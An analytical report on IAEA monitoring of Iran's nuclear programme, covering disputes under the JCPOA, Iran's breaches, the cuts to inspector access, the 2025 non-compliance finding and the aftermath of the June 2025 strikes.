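Before the deal, the IAEA had published more detail about Iran's programme. Albright and Stricker wanted the agency to report Iran's whole stock of enriched uranium, including exempted material, its quarterly production at Natanz, and the number of centrifuge rotors it had made. They also wanted the agency to describe disputes over the deal's text, including one about an allegation that Iran was using "quality assurance" at the Kalaye Electric workshop as cover for more mechanical tests of centrifuges than the deal allowed.

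The agency began to break down its stockpile figures by chemical form in February 2017, which answered part of the complaint. Blanc and Acton note that the parties also received monitoring information that the public did not. Governments could therefore check Iran's performance in more detail than outside experts, who were limited to the published reports but were best placed to notice if the governments had agreed to overlook something.

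#### Military sites

By September 2017 inspectors had not visited any Iranian military site under the deal. IAEA officials told Reuters they had "no reason to ask" (Daily Sabah, *UN nuclear watchdog sees no need to check Iran military sites*, 2017). A request needed new and credible information, because the 2015 assessment had formally closed the inquiry into past weapons work and the agency had to vet whatever governments gave it. Amano later called the value of visits to military sites "overly exaggerated" (Manson, *U.N. Nuclear Agency Counters Trump Objections to Iran Deal*, 2017).

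The critics thought the agency was avoiding a confrontation. Iranian officials had said publicly that military sites were off limits. Albright and Stricker noted that inspectors had not returned to Parchin, where samples taken in 2015 had contained two unexplained uranium particles. Albright and Stricker had also learned that the IAEA wanted to visit Sharif University in Tehran, which had links to past undeclared work, but settled for written or spoken answers.

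The IAEA repeatedly reported that it had access to all the places it "needed to visit", but the agency itself decided which places those were. Its reports therefore rule out an unresolved refusal, but they do not show whether Iran would have admitted inspectors to a sensitive military building, because no one had asked Iran to do so.

#### Weapons-design work

Section T of Annex I bans work on four things: computer models of nuclear explosions, systems for detonating explosives at many points at once, equipment such as very fast cameras for studying those explosions, and explosively driven neutron sources. The Joint Commission could approve the detonation systems and the equipment for studying explosions for other purposes, subject to monitoring.

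Albright and Heinonen (2017), in *Iran's Military Sites and the Nuclear Deal*, argued that the IAEA should routinely verify the bans in Section T. They noted that inspectors regularly visited Natanz without anyone accusing Iran of cheating there, and thought Section T called for the same approach, with Iran declaring its relevant equipment and inspectors checking that nobody was misusing it. They had reason to think Iran had something to declare, since it had acknowledged working on multi-point detonation for conventional purposes and had once bought two Russian-made high-speed cameras. They knew of no Joint Commission approval for either. The IAEA did not mention Section T in its quarterly reports until June 2017, and then only in one general sentence.

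Amano admitted that "our tools are limited", according to VietNamNet's *IAEA chief calls for clarity on disputed section of Iran nuclear deal*. Iran had promised declarations or access elsewhere in the deal, but he found no such promise in Section T. Russia held that the IAEA had no authority over Section T because the section does not mention the agency.

Blanc (2017), in *There Is No Crisis in JCPOA Section T*, answered that the JCPOA, Resolution 2231 and the Board had all called for the IAEA to verify Iran's nuclear commitments, including Section T. He thought an Iranian declaration would be incomplete and misleading, and that a precise list of banned equipment might in effect permit anything just below its thresholds. The US intelligence agencies still held that Iran had stopped its weapons programme in 2003. An article in War on the Rocks, an online magazine, conceded that nobody could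 verify the ban on computer modelling, but argued that this did not matter much.

Blanc was persuasive on the agency's authority but less so on the declaration. An incomplete declaration can still help inspectors, who can compare it with other evidence and ask about the omissions. Without a declaration, they had to wait for a tip or a suspicious purchase. Western governments and the IAEA wanted the Joint Commission to clarify the section, but Russia's position was an obstacle.

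### The US withdrawal

American law required the administration to report to Congress on the deal every 90 days. On 13 October 2017 President Donald Trump declined to certify that lifting sanctions was "appropriate and proportionate" to what Iran had done. This was a judgement about whether the deal was worthwhile, and it did not depend on a breach by Iran. In January 2018 he gave the European governments until 12 May to agree on changes to the deal, but he announced the American withdrawal on 8 May.

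Trump (2018), in *Remarks on the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, objected mainly to the deal's terms. Its limits expired, it did not cover missiles or Iran's conduct in the region, and it gave inspectors no unqualified right to enter military sites. He said Iran could come close to a bomb "even if Iran fully complies". He also said that documents Israel had published the week before proved Iran had lied about its past.

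The written order, the White House's *Ceasing United States Participation in the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, did allege violations. In it Trump cited the two heavy-water excesses of 2016, which Iran had corrected well over a year earlier. He also cited Iran's declarations that it would refuse access to military sites, which he considered to be in conflict with the Additional Protocol. Refusing a request would have been a breach, but the IAEA had not reported any refusal. No current finding by the agency supported the decision. Its next quarterly report, dated 24 May 2018, contained these results:

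| Subject | Limit | IAEA's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment level | 3.67% | Not exceeded |
| Enriched uranium | 202.8 kg of uranium | 123.9 kg |
| Centrifuges in the main plant at Natanz | 5,060 | No more than 5,060 |
| Centrifuges at Fordow | 1,044, without uranium | 1,026 installed and 18 stored, no nuclear material |
| Heavy water | 130 tonnes | 120.3 tonnes |

The order gave officials at most 180 days to restore all the sanctions the United States had lifted or waived. The complaint about expiring limits was serious, since Iran could lawfully have built a much larger programme after 2031. But withdrawal brought the problem forward, and Iran exceeded the uranium cap in July 2019, eleven and a half years before the cap was due to expire.

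### Inspections after the withdrawal

The IAEA's work in Iran did not depend on American participation, because the Security Council had requested the work and the Board had authorised it. The agency also had enough money in the short term. It needed €5.1 million in donations for 2018 and had €6.1 million available a week after the withdrawal.

Iran's cooperation became slightly less smooth in spring 2018. In its May report the IAEA added that "timely and proactive cooperation" in giving access would enhance confidence. Diplomats told Reuters that one inspection in April had gone "down to the wire" (Israel Hayom (2018)). Amano said in June that Iran could have been quicker in some cases but that this was "not uncommon" in safeguards, as Dawn reported. A year later the agency still had access everywhere it needed to go, and it changed its wording to say that Iran's timely cooperation "enhances"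 confidence, instead of "would enhance" (Arms Control Law's *May 31, 2019 IAEA Director General’s Report on Verification of UNSCR 2231* (2019)).

### Iran's breaches from July 2019

Iran stayed within the limits for a year after the withdrawal while it waited for the other parties to make up for the American sanctions. On 8 May 2019 President Rouhani announced that Iran would no longer observe the cap on its uranium stockpile, and would also enrich above 3.67% if the remaining parties did not deliver sanctions relief within 60 days (Arms Control Association's *With Further Nuclear Moves, Iran Seeks to Leverage Promised Sanctions Relief*). Iran then broke the limits one after another.

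| Date | Limit | What the IAEA found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2019 | 202.8 kg of enriched uranium | 205.0 kg |
| 8 July 2019 | Enrichment to 3.67% | Enrichment above 3.67% at Natanz; Iran put the level at about 4.5% |
| September 2019 | Restricted research on advanced centrifuges | Additional machines installed, some of them accumulating enriched uranium |
| 9 November 2019 | No enrichment at Fordow | Enrichment under way |
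| 18 November 2019 | 130 tonnes of heavy water | More than 130 tonnes |
| November 2020 | 202.8 kg of enriched uranium | 2,443 kg |
| January 2021 | Enrichment to 3.67% | Enrichment to 20% at Fordow |

The IAEA's *July 2019 Board Report* (2019) recorded the first breach as an excess of about 1%. The second breach showed the value of the online enrichment monitor. Iran told the agency on 7 July that it would enrich to as much as 5%, and the next day the IAEA confirmed from its monitors that the level had passed 3.67%. Laboratory analysis of samples would have taken about three weeks. A level of 4.5% is more than a fifth above the 3.67% limit, which the monitor can detect reliably.

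The stockpile grew slowly at first. By the end of August 2019 it had reached the equivalent of 357 kg of gas, against the permitted 300 kg (Bloomberg's *Iran Continues Breaching Uranium Stockpile and Enrichment Limits*), and by early November the IAEA reported the equivalent of 551 kg. These figures correspond to about 241 and 372 kg of uranium alone, well short of the 739 kg at 3.67% needed for one bomb. The Iran Primer judged that summer's breaches reversible and too small to significantly change breakout time.

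By November 2019, not all of Iran's violations were reversible. Iran could ship out uranium or disconnect machines, but it would keep the knowledge it had gained from running advanced centrifuges. Albright and Stricker (2019), in *Iran Commits Multiple Violations of the Nuclear Deal, Several Non-Reversible*, listed many violations, including the new enrichment at Fordow, which TRT World (2019) also reported.

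In January 2020 Iran announced that it would no longer observe any operational limit on enrichment but would continue to cooperate with the IAEA. In November 2020, when the uranium stock was twelve times the cap, Grossi reported no change in Iran's cooperation with the monitoring, according to the Congressional Research Service. Inspectors could still measure how far Iran was exceeding the limits.

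This combination served Iran's aim of getting the other governments to restore its economic benefits, because an accurate, public count of each breach increased the pressure on them. Since Iran announced most of its steps in advance, the IAEA's reports from this period are good evidence that the agency could measure a declared programme, but weaker evidence that it could have caught a secret one.

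The parties disagreed about whether Iran's steps were unlawful. Rouhani relied on the clause that let Iran stop performing its commitments if sanctions returned. The E3 rejected this argument, though the US government accepted that the deal's terms allowed Iran to do this. On 14 January 2020 the E3 took the matter to the deal's 35-day dispute process. The Congressional Research Service found no public evidence that any government acted under that process. Iran claimed that it had already exhausted the same process over the American withdrawal. The parties did not dispute the IAEA's figures, but nobody could use those figures to determine which side had broken the deal first.

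### The archive and the warehouse

The undeclared sites were a harder test for the inspectors. In January 2018 Israeli agents took a large archive of documents about Iran's past weapons work from a building in Tehran. Israel made the archive public on 30 April, and in September it identified a warehouse in Tehran's Turquzabad district as another place connected with secret nuclear work.

The IAEA did not act at once on Israel's announcement. Diplomatic sources told AFP that inspectors took samples at the warehouse in the spring of 2019. On 7 November the agency told a special meeting of the Board that it had found particles of natural uranium "of anthropogenic origin" at an undeclared location, meaning that people had processed the uranium but not enriched it. The agency did not publicly name the location, but media reports cited in FDD's *Uranium Particles Found in Iran* (2019) identified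 it as Turquzabad. Iranian officials confirmed which warehouse it was but denied that it had belonged to the country's atomic energy organisation (Albright, Burkhard and colleagues, *Presence of Undeclared Natural Uranium at the Turquz-Abad Nuclear Weaponization Storage Location*, 2019).

The finding was strong evidence that undeclared nuclear material, or equipment contaminated with it, had been at the site. It did not establish when the material or equipment had been there or what Iran had used it for. Later that November, the acting Director General, Cornel Feruta, said Iran had provided no additional information to explain the particles (IAEA, *Acting Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors*).

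The report to the Board came about fourteen months after Israel's announcement. The agency spent some of that time assessing the tip and analysing the samples, which the deal's 24-day access procedure would not have shortened. Routine inspections of declared sites had not led the agency to the warehouse, and it needed intelligence from Israel, a government hostile to both Iran and the deal. It then used its own inspectors and laboratories to establish what was there, so other governments did not have to rely on Israel's word.

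### The refusal of 2020

By March 2020 the IAEA had questions about possible activities before 2004 at three more undeclared sites. Iran had refused access to two of them in January, and the agency saw little value in visiting the third, which Iran had demolished and cleared long before. Diplomats told reporters that the Israeli archive had prompted at least some of the questions. Iran objected that it had no duty to answer allegations based on fabricated intelligence.

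The critics had predicted this kind of refusal in 2017. It also supported the agency's earlier insistence on having specific information before making a request. Because the agency had a defined question about nuclear material and a legal claim under the Additional Protocol, Grossi could take Iran's refusal to the Board. He reported in June that Iran's conduct was "adversely affecting" the agency's ability to resolve the matter. On 19 June the Board voted 25 to 2, with 7 abstentions, to call on Iran to provide prompt access. Russia and China cast the two votes against, but neither has a veto on the Board. The Board did not formally find Iran in non-compliance.

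Grossi travelled to Tehran in August and reached an agreement under which Iran let inspectors into the two sites. The IAEA in turn stated that, based on the information it had at the time, it had no further requests for access to undeclared places. By the end of September inspectors had taken samples at both sites, and these samples also turned out to contain particles of processed uranium.

The visits therefore raised new questions about where the uranium had come from and where it was now. The seven-month delay probably hindered the inspectors less than it would have at an active site, because they were looking for traces of work done more than 16 years earlier.

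### The failed attempt at snapback

The settlement came six days after the United States tried to bring back all UN sanctions. Under Resolution 2231, a UN embargo on selling major conventional weapons to Iran was due to end on 18 October 2020. The United States asked the Security Council to extend the embargo, but on 14 August only the United States and the Dominican Republic voted in favour. Russia and China voted against, and the other eleven members abstained.

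On 20 August the US secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, notified the Council of significant non-performance by Iran, the step that starts snapback. The IAEA had documented Iran's breaches, but opponents objected that only a "JCPOA participant State" could give such a notice. Pompeo argued that Resolution 2231 lists the United States as a participant and that nobody had amended it. Opponents replied that the United States had ended its participation two years earlier, in an order with that decision in its title.

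Thirteen of the other fourteen Council members rejected the American notice. Indonesia, which held the Council's presidency, declined to act on it, and the Council never voted on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. On 19 September the United States nevertheless declared that the sanctions had returned. Hardly any other government agreed, and the UN did not restore the bodies that had enforced the sanctions. The arms embargo expired in October. President Joe Biden's administration withdrew the American claim in February 2021.

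Both sides had a plausible reading of the text. The United States read it literally, while the other side relied on the purpose of the procedure, which was to protect parties that were still complying with the deal. No court had the authority to choose between them, so the outcome depended on how many governments would treat the sanctions as in force. Snapback had removed the veto over restoring sanctions, but it worked only if other states accepted that the complaining state was entitled to use it. Better verification would not have resolved the disagreement, because nobody disputed how much uranium Iran had.

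### The law of December 2020

Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the scientist widely regarded as the leader of Iran's former weapons programme, died on 27 November 2020 in an attack near Tehran that Iran blamed on Israel. Four days later the Iranian parliament passed a law requiring the government to expand the nuclear programme, and the Guardian Council, which reviews Iranian legislation, approved it on 2 December. Rouhani's government opposed the law as harmful to diplomacy but had to carry it out.

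The law required Iran to produce at least 120 kg of uranium enriched to 20% each year, close to the 126 kg needed as feed for one bomb. It also required the government to install many more advanced centrifuges and build a plant for making uranium metal. On 4 January 2021 Iran began enriching to 20% at Fordow, and the IAEA confirmed it the same day. Enriching uranium to 20% takes about 90% of the enrichment work needed for a weapon.

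The other main provision required the government to stop applying the Additional Protocol and end the monitoring that went beyond the safeguards agreement if the remaining parties did not restore Iran's access to banking and oil markets within about two months. Until then, Iran had used its uranium and centrifuges as leverage and left the monitoring intact. On 15 February it told the IAEA that the restrictions would begin on 23 February.

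## February 2021 to June 2025: monitoring is cut back

### What stopped and what continued

In a letter of 15 February 2021, Iran listed eight measures that it would stop implementing on 23 February. The list, which the IAEA passed on to its Board, covered the Additional Protocol, modified Code 3.1 and all monitoring based solely on the JCPOA. Four days earlier, Grossi had warned Iran that without these measures the agency might be unable to report factually on the programme, or to recover the knowledge it would need to resume its work later.

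The safeguards agreement of 1974 remained in force, so inspectors could still visit Iran's declared plants and measure the uranium there.

| Subject | Before 23 February 2021 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment plants | Inspections, daily access on request, readings from the online monitors | Regular inspections, without daily access or the readings |
| Enriched uranium | The whole stockpile, including gas inside the cascades | Uranium that had left the cascades, with Iranian estimates for the rest |
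| Centrifuge rotors and bellows | Iranian declarations, counts by inspectors, cameras | No information |
| Uranium ore concentrate | Iranian declarations, seals, cameras | No information |
| Heavy water | Measurements of stocks and production | Satellite images of the plant |
| Undeclared places | Short-notice access under the Additional Protocol | No such access |
| New facilities | Notice as soon as Iran decided to build | Notice "in due time" |

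Grossi disputed one of these steps, telling Iran on 16 February that modified Code 3.1 was a legal obligation it could not suspend on its own. Iran has since maintained that the code was one of its voluntary measures under the JCPOA. The IAEA has the better argument, as it did when Iran took the same step in 2007, but it could not enforce the rule. In June 2023 Iran's atomic energy organisation announced that it had chosen sites for new reactors, and according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), Iran never supplied the early design information.

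The IAEA inspected Iran more often in 2024 than it had under the full JCPOA. *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (Iran's Permanent Mission to the IAEA, 2025) cites 493 inspections and 1,260 inspector-days in Iran in 2024, compared with the 432 inspections and 1,103 person-days reported for 2019. Iran offered these numbers as proof of its cooperation, but the growth of its declared plants explains them better, because inspectors had more uranium and more cascades to check. The agency still knew much less about everything outside those plants than it had under the full JCPOA.

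### The stopgap

On 21 February 2021, two days before the restrictions began, Grossi reached a temporary arrangement with Salehi's organisation, the AEOI. Under the AEOI and IAEA's *Joint Statement by the Vice-President of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021), Iran would keep applying its safeguards agreement in full, and the IAEA would continue its "necessary" monitoring for up to three months. The cameras, online enrichment monitors and electronic seals would keep recording, but Iran would hold the data. The IAEA would receive them only if Iran returned to its commitments under the deal.

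This arrangement preserved evidence but prevented timely detection. If Iran had taken centrifuges out of storage in March 2021, a camera would have recorded it, but no inspector could have watched the recording until governments revived the deal. Grossi called the arrangement a temporary solution and said it did not replace what the agency had before.

The two sides soon disagreed about whether the arrangement still existed. On 24 May Grossi and Salehi agreed to extend the arrangement by a month. Four days later Iran wrote that it had let the arrangement expire and had merely decided not to erase the recordings for up to a month. After 24 June Iran stopped answering Grossi's letters on the subject. The IAEA said Iranian authorities had indicated informally that the equipment was still running.

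The equipment also needed maintenance. The devices in Iran did not transmit data to Vienna, and the IAEA's standard practice is to service such equipment at least every three months. The three months ended around 24 August 2021. On 12 September Grossi and Salehi's successor, Mohammad Eslami, agreed that inspectors could service the devices and replace the storage media, which would stay in Iran under the seals of both sides. Inspectors did so between 20 and 22 September at every location except a workshop at Karaj that made centrifuge rotor tubes and bellows.

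### The workshop at Karaj

Iranian officials said a "terrorist attack" had damaged the Karaj workshop on 23 June 2021. Iran then removed the IAEA's four cameras and did not show them to inspectors until 4 September. One had been destroyed, another was severely damaged, and two looked intact. The inspectors recovered the storage media from three cameras and put them under seal without examining them. The destroyed camera's storage medium and recording unit were missing.

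The IAEA wanted new cameras in the workshop before production resumed. It reported on 26 September that Iran had turned inspectors away when they arrived that day. Iran's ambassador argued that the September agreement did not cover Karaj, because security and judicial investigations there were still under way. Grossi replied that the agreement had excluded no location. EA WorldView reported that Iran had resumed making parts for advanced centrifuges by mid-November. It also reported IAEA complaints that Iranian guards were conducting "excessively invasive physical searches" of inspectors.

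Iran let the IAEA install replacement cameras by the end of December, about six months after the attack. The following month the agency moved its surveillance to another site that had taken over the work. The attack can explain why the original cameras stopped, and an investigation might justify a short delay, but neither explains why Iran would restart production of centrifuge parts before letting the cameras back in.

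### The removal of the cameras

In March 2022 Iran and the IAEA agreed on steps to settle the questions about uranium at undeclared sites, but in May Grossi reported that the questions remained open. On 8 June the Board called on Iran to act urgently. Thirty members voted for the resolution and only Russia and China voted against it, according to The New Arab's *Iran to remove 27 nuclear surveillance cameras*.

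Iran announced the same day that it had switched off two IAEA devices at Natanz, and by the next day it had begun removing 27 cameras, according to Gambrell's *Iran Pulls U.N. Nuke Cameras in Possible "Fatal Blow" to Deal* (2022). About 40 cameras covered by the safeguards agreement stayed in place, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran to remove monitoring cameras*. Murphy (2022) reported for Reuters that inspectors took down the cameras at a research centre in Tehran and two centrifuge workshops in Esfahan, then stored them and their recordings at those sites under IAEA seal.

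The removal ended the stopgap, since there was no longer anything to record. According to the Arms Control Association, Grossi said the IAEA would lose its continuity of knowledge in three to four weeks, and that this would be a "fatal blow" to efforts to restore the deal. A restored deal's limits on centrifuges would have been hard to verify if nobody outside Iran knew how many the country had.

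### Why inspectors could not close the gap later

Continuity of knowledge matters most for things that inspectors cannot reconstruct from what they find when they return. Centrifuges are the clearest example, because a count in one hall gives no information about machines elsewhere. To work out how many are missing, the IAEA would need to know how many Iran had made:

H = N₀ + rT − B − N₁

Here H is the number of hidden machines, N₀ is the number at the start of the gap, r is the production rate, T is the length of the gap, B is the number that broke or were scrapped, and N₁ is the number that inspectors count at the end. The inspectors know N₀, T and N₁, which leaves one equation with three unknowns. They depend on what Iran tells them for two of these, r and B.

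Suppose that Iran had 1,000 centrifuges when the monitoring stopped and that inspectors return after 24 months. Iran declares that it made 100 machines a month and scrapped 200, and it shows the inspectors 3,200. The declaration balances, because 1,000 + 2,400 − 200 = 3,200. But the inspectors would count the same 3,200 machines in each of these cases:

| True production per month | Made in 24 months | Hidden machines |
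|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2,400 | 0 |
| 110 | 2,640 | 240 |
| 125 | 3,000 | 600 |
| 150 | 3,600 | 1,200 |

An error of only ten machines a month would leave 240 unaccounted for after 24 months, and 510 after the 51 months from February 2021 to May 2025.

Even 240 hidden centrifuges could turn 60% uranium into enough material for one bomb in less than six weeks. This estimate assumes that each machine does about 5 SWU of work a year, the rate implied by the IAEA's production figures for two cascades of advanced IR-6 centrifuges at Fordow in spring 2025. It also assumes that Iran could get the 60% uranium to the hidden plant, but inspectors were still watching that stock.

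Factory logs, purchases of carbon fibre and interviews with workers could help narrow the range, though most of this evidence would come from Iran. The recordings would have been much better evidence, but they had a gap at Karaj and ended in June 2022. The raw material was also uncertain, because Iran had been making rotor tubes from carbon fibre that the IAEA had not continuously monitored. New cameras would stop the range from growing but would not narrow it.

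Uranium is easier to account for after a gap in monitoring, because inspectors can compare a declared plant's feed with its product and waste. That check is weaker if Iran has a source of uranium that inspectors don't know about, so the loss of data on ore concentrate also mattered.

In its quarterly report of 31 May 2025, the IAEA said it had lost continuity of knowledge about centrifuges, rotors, bellows, heavy water and ore concentrate, and could not restore it. Rauf (2025), a former head of verification and security policy at the agency, writes in *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* that Iran by then had more than 20,000 centrifuges in its three enrichment plants. Inspectors had counted those centrifuges but could not say whether there were others.

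### Enrichment to 60%

On 11 April 2021, an incident at the main enrichment plant at Natanz disrupted inspectors' access. Six days later, the IAEA verified that Iran was enriching uranium to 60% in the pilot plant there. Iran's stock of 60% uranium grew from 10 kg in August 2021 to 408.6 kg in May 2025. That was enough for nine bombs, at about 42 kg each, if Iran enriched it further.

Production sped up sharply in December 2024, when Iran began feeding two cascades at Fordow with 20% uranium instead of 5%. Since much of the enrichment work was already done, the same machines could make far more of the final product, over 34 kg a month, which is enough for another bomb about every five weeks.

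Inspectors had verified every cylinder of 60% uranium that the two plants had produced. Iran argued that such enrichment was lawful because the NPT sets no limit on enrichment levels and the stock was under safeguards. That reading of the treaty is correct, but inspectors would have had little time to raise the alarm if Iran had enriched the stock to weapons grade. A separative work calculation suggests that the centrifuges at Fordow could have made enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb in about a week, not counting the time needed to rearrange the cascades. Laboratory analysis of a sample took longer than that, and the IAEA no longer had the JCPOA's online monitors or daily access for faster warning.

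### The events of 2023

In early 2023 the IAEA questioned Iran about uranium particles from Fordow enriched to as much as 83.7%, close to weapons grade. Particles alone do not show that Iran had collected material at that level. Enrichment levels fluctuate while a plant is running, and samples taken in April 2021, just after Iran started making 60% uranium, had reached 63%. The jump to 83.7% was much larger and needed an explanation. The IAEA later considered its questions answered, according to the Congressional Research Service. Ordinary environmental sampling could therefore still detect unusual enrichment at a declared plant two years after Iran had cut back the monitoring.

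Grossi and the AEOI issued a joint statement on 4 March 2023. In it, Iran said it was ready to provide information and access concerning the undeclared sites and agreed to allow "further appropriate verification and monitoring activities". Grossi told reporters that these were the measures Iran had suspended in 2021, but the statement did not list them.

The IAEA then installed extra monitors for highly enriched uranium at Fordow and the pilot plant, and put cameras back in workshops that made centrifuge parts. It also closed its questions about one of the three undeclared sites still under investigation. Progress stopped after these steps. In September Iran withdrew the accreditation of several experienced inspectors, and by November Grossi was saying the joint statement was at a standstill. Iran blamed the IAEA for refusing to discuss how to carry it out.

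Iran had a legal right to reject inspectors and pointed out that more than 120 others remained accredited. But the number remaining is a poor measure of the damage, because inspectors who have worked in a plant for years are more likely than newcomers to notice a changed pipe or an odd entry in the accounts. The IAEA said the way Iran had used this right undermined the agency's ability to apply safeguards effectively.

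### Two explanations for the cuts

Iran presented the cuts as a response to other governments' conduct. According to Iran's Permanent Mission to the IAEA, the United States had left the deal and restored sanctions, the Europeans had failed to deliver the promised benefits, and the JCPOA therefore entitled Iran to stop its voluntary measures. The mission also accused Israel of sabotaging the nuclear programme and assassinating its scientists. The early sequence of events supports much of this account. Iran kept the full monitoring for almost three years after the American withdrawal, and its parliament passed, four days after Fakhrizadeh's death, the law that ended it.

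The other explanation is that Iran used access to put pressure on governments. The December 2020 law made inspections depend on sanctions relief. In February 2021 Iran's envoy to the IAEA said that all the voluntary measures would resume if US sanctions were "effectively lifted", the International Crisis Group reported. Iran also made the release of the recordings conditional on the deal's revival. Later, Iran took several steps shortly after the Board criticized it.

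| Board resolution | What Iran did next |
|---|---|
| 8 June 2022 | Began removing 27 cameras within a day |
| 17 November 2022 | Started making 60% uranium at Fordow within days |
| 21 November 2024 | Sharply increased production of 60% uranium at Fordow from 5 December |

Iran itself linked the inspectors' lost accreditation to what it called the political action of France, Germany and the United Kingdom on the Board.

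Sanctions and sabotage help explain why Iran ended the extra monitoring in 2021, but not the timing of its later steps. American sanctions were in force throughout, and the Board's resolutions concerned duties under the safeguards agreement, which predated the JCPOA and did not depend on it. Iran's later steps fit retaliation better than bargaining, because Iran could have offered an unbroken set of recordings to governments trying to restore the deal, and the recordings lost much of their value once the cameras were removed.

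### The report of 31 May 2025

In November 2024 the Board asked Grossi for a comprehensive assessment of possible undeclared nuclear material in Iran. The IAEA delivered it on 31 May 2025, the same day as its quarterly report. In the assessment, the agency concluded that three sites had belonged to "an undeclared structured nuclear programme" that lasted until the early 2000s, and that some of the work had used undeclared material, according to Reuters' *IAEA report says Iran had secret activities with undeclared nuclear material* (2025). Albright, Burkhard and Stricker's *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (2025) describes the agency's findings on four sites in more detail.

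| Site | IAEA's assessment |
|---|---|
| Lavizan-Shian | In 2003 Iran processed natural uranium there for neutron sources, which start the chain reaction in a bomb |
| Marivan | In 2003 Iran carried out explosive tests, four of them with full-scale hemispherical implosion systems |
| Varamin | Iran ran a secret pilot plant for converting uranium and emptied it in late 2003 and early 2004 |
| Turquzabad | Iran stored nuclear material or contaminated equipment there from 2009 to 2018, then moved it to an unknown place |

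The IAEA also could not account for some uranium metal that Iran had made in laboratory experiments between 1995 and 2000. The experiments had produced only about 10 kg of undeclared metal, far less than the six tonnes of natural uranium needed for a bomb, but the metal was evidence that Iran's declarations were incomplete. The findings about Marivan were more serious, because they are hard to reconcile with the IAEA's 2015 assessment that Iran's weapons work had not gone beyond studies and acquiring certain skills.

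Albright and colleagues report that the agency had conclusive evidence that Iran had obtained confidential IAEA documents, including questions inspectors were planning to ask. A state that knows the questions in advance can prepare its answers and clean up the places inspectors are likely to check.

Iran rejected the assessment. It said the IAEA had relied on forged documents from Israel, had raised some allegations without first discussing them with Iran, and had reopened matters that the Board closed in 2015. It blamed sabotage for the uranium particles at Varamin and Turquzabad. The objection to the Israeli documents has some merit, since outsiders could not examine most of them. But the IAEA's own inspectors had found the particles, and the agency did not consider Iran's explanations technically credible.

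The claim about 2015 is weaker. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* argues that the agency was tracing nuclear material, which the safeguards agreement requires Iran to account for regardless of its age. The article also stresses that the IAEA had found no credible indications of a current undeclared programme. This offers only limited reassurance, because the agency had been without the Additional Protocol, its main tool for finding such a programme, for more than four years.

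### The non-compliance finding

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement for the first time since 2005. France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States had proposed the resolution. Nineteen members voted for it and eleven abstained. Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against it, and two members did not vote, according to The Asia Business Daily's *IAEA Adopts Resolution on Iran's Failure to Fulfill Nuclear Inspection Obligations*.

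The finding rested on Iran's failure since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared material and activities. In the resolution published by the IAEA, the Board found that the agency was "not able to verify" that no diversion had taken place, but it did not accuse Iran of diverting uranium to a weapon. Iran's ambassador, Najafi (2025), replied in *Statement by H.E Reza Najafi* that the resolution was "legally flawed" because the agency had no evidence of diversion. The IAEA had concluded for 2024 that Iran's declared material remained in peaceful use. But the safeguards agreement also covers undeclared material, and it allowed the Board to act on the agency's inability to verify.

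Support on the Board had shrunk from 30 votes in June 2022 to 19. A formal finding was a more serious step than an appeal for cooperation, and the United States and Iran were negotiating at the time. The Arms Control Association had warned that a censure, however justified, could wreck those talks and provoke Iran into reducing access again. The Board expressed support for the talks in its resolution and put off the required report to the UN Security Council.

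Iran told the IAEA the same day that it intended to establish a new enrichment plant at Esfahan. It offered to let inspectors examine the design information at the site, and they planned to go there on 13 June. The agency cancelled the visit when Israel attacked Iran that morning.

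## June 2025 to December 2026: war and the loss of access

### The strikes of June 2025

Israel bombed Iran from 13 to 24 June 2025, and on 22 June the United States attacked three Iranian nuclear facilities. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants then known to be working, two at Natanz and one at Fordow. They also hit plants at Esfahan that converted uranium and made fuel. The IAEA stopped its inspections when the bombing began. According to Rauf, the inspectors moved to a UN compound in Tehran, and by the end of the month the agency had withdrawn them all for their safety.

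Inspectors had routine access to Iran's enrichment work for 23 years, by Rauf's count, and kept it through every earlier dispute. The attacks in June 2025 ended their work before Iran had made any decision about it.

As the strikes began, Iran told the agency that it had taken "special measures" to protect its nuclear equipment and material and would explain them in due time. If those measures included moving enriched uranium, the agency's records of the uranium's location went out of date within hours. The safeguards agreement requires a state to report "without delay" any unusual incident that might have caused a loss of nuclear material. The bombing of a plant that contains uranium is clearly such an incident, but in June 2026 the IAEA was still waiting for the report.

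### The suspension law and the Cairo agreement

On 2 July 2025 President Masoud Pezeshkian signed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. It gave Iran's Supreme National Security Council the power to withhold inspections until certain security conditions were met. Iran said it was still committed to its safeguards agreement and that the council would consider the agency's requests case by case.

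Grossi replied that Iran could not suspend the agreement under any circumstances. According to the IAEA, he proposed that Iran first send a special report on its enriched uranium, along with updated design information for the bombed plants. The two sides would then discuss how inspectors could enter them. At the end of July the agency reminded Iran that it aims to detect the diversion of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month, a standard by which its next check was already overdue.

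Inspectors returned in late August, but only to the Bushehr nuclear power plant. Rauf explains that Russia had insisted on verification of the refuelling there, to meet the terms of its nuclear cooperation agreement with Iran. On 9 September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed an agreement in Cairo on inspections after the attacks. It set out procedures for all of Iran's declared facilities, including the bombed ones. Iran agreed to report on the condition of the bombed facilities and the uranium in them, but the agreement set no deadline.

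The two men signed during the snapback countdown, which the E3 had triggered in late August. Iran's reported conditions for full cooperation with the inspectors included a promise that the sanctions would not return, guarantees against further attacks, and acceptance of its enrichment. Iranian diplomats made a last approach at the UN General Assembly in late September but failed to win over the E3 or the United States. The six old resolutions applied again from 28 September.

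The timing suggests that the threat of sanctions helped produce the Cairo agreement. By carrying out the threat, the E3 gave up that leverage, but they would have lost it three weeks later anyway, when Resolution 2231 was due to end.

### The end of the deal

On 18 October 2025, Iran told the United Nations that Resolution 2231 had expired and that all nuclear-related UN sanctions had ended with it. The E3 and the IAEA's Board of Governors took the opposite view.

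| Question | Iran | The E3 and the Board |
|---|---|---|
| Did snapback restore the six earlier resolutions? | No, any measure based on it is void | Yes, from 28 September 2025 |
| Do UN nuclear sanctions apply after 18 October 2025? | No, they expired with Resolution 2231 | Yes, and they have no expiry date |
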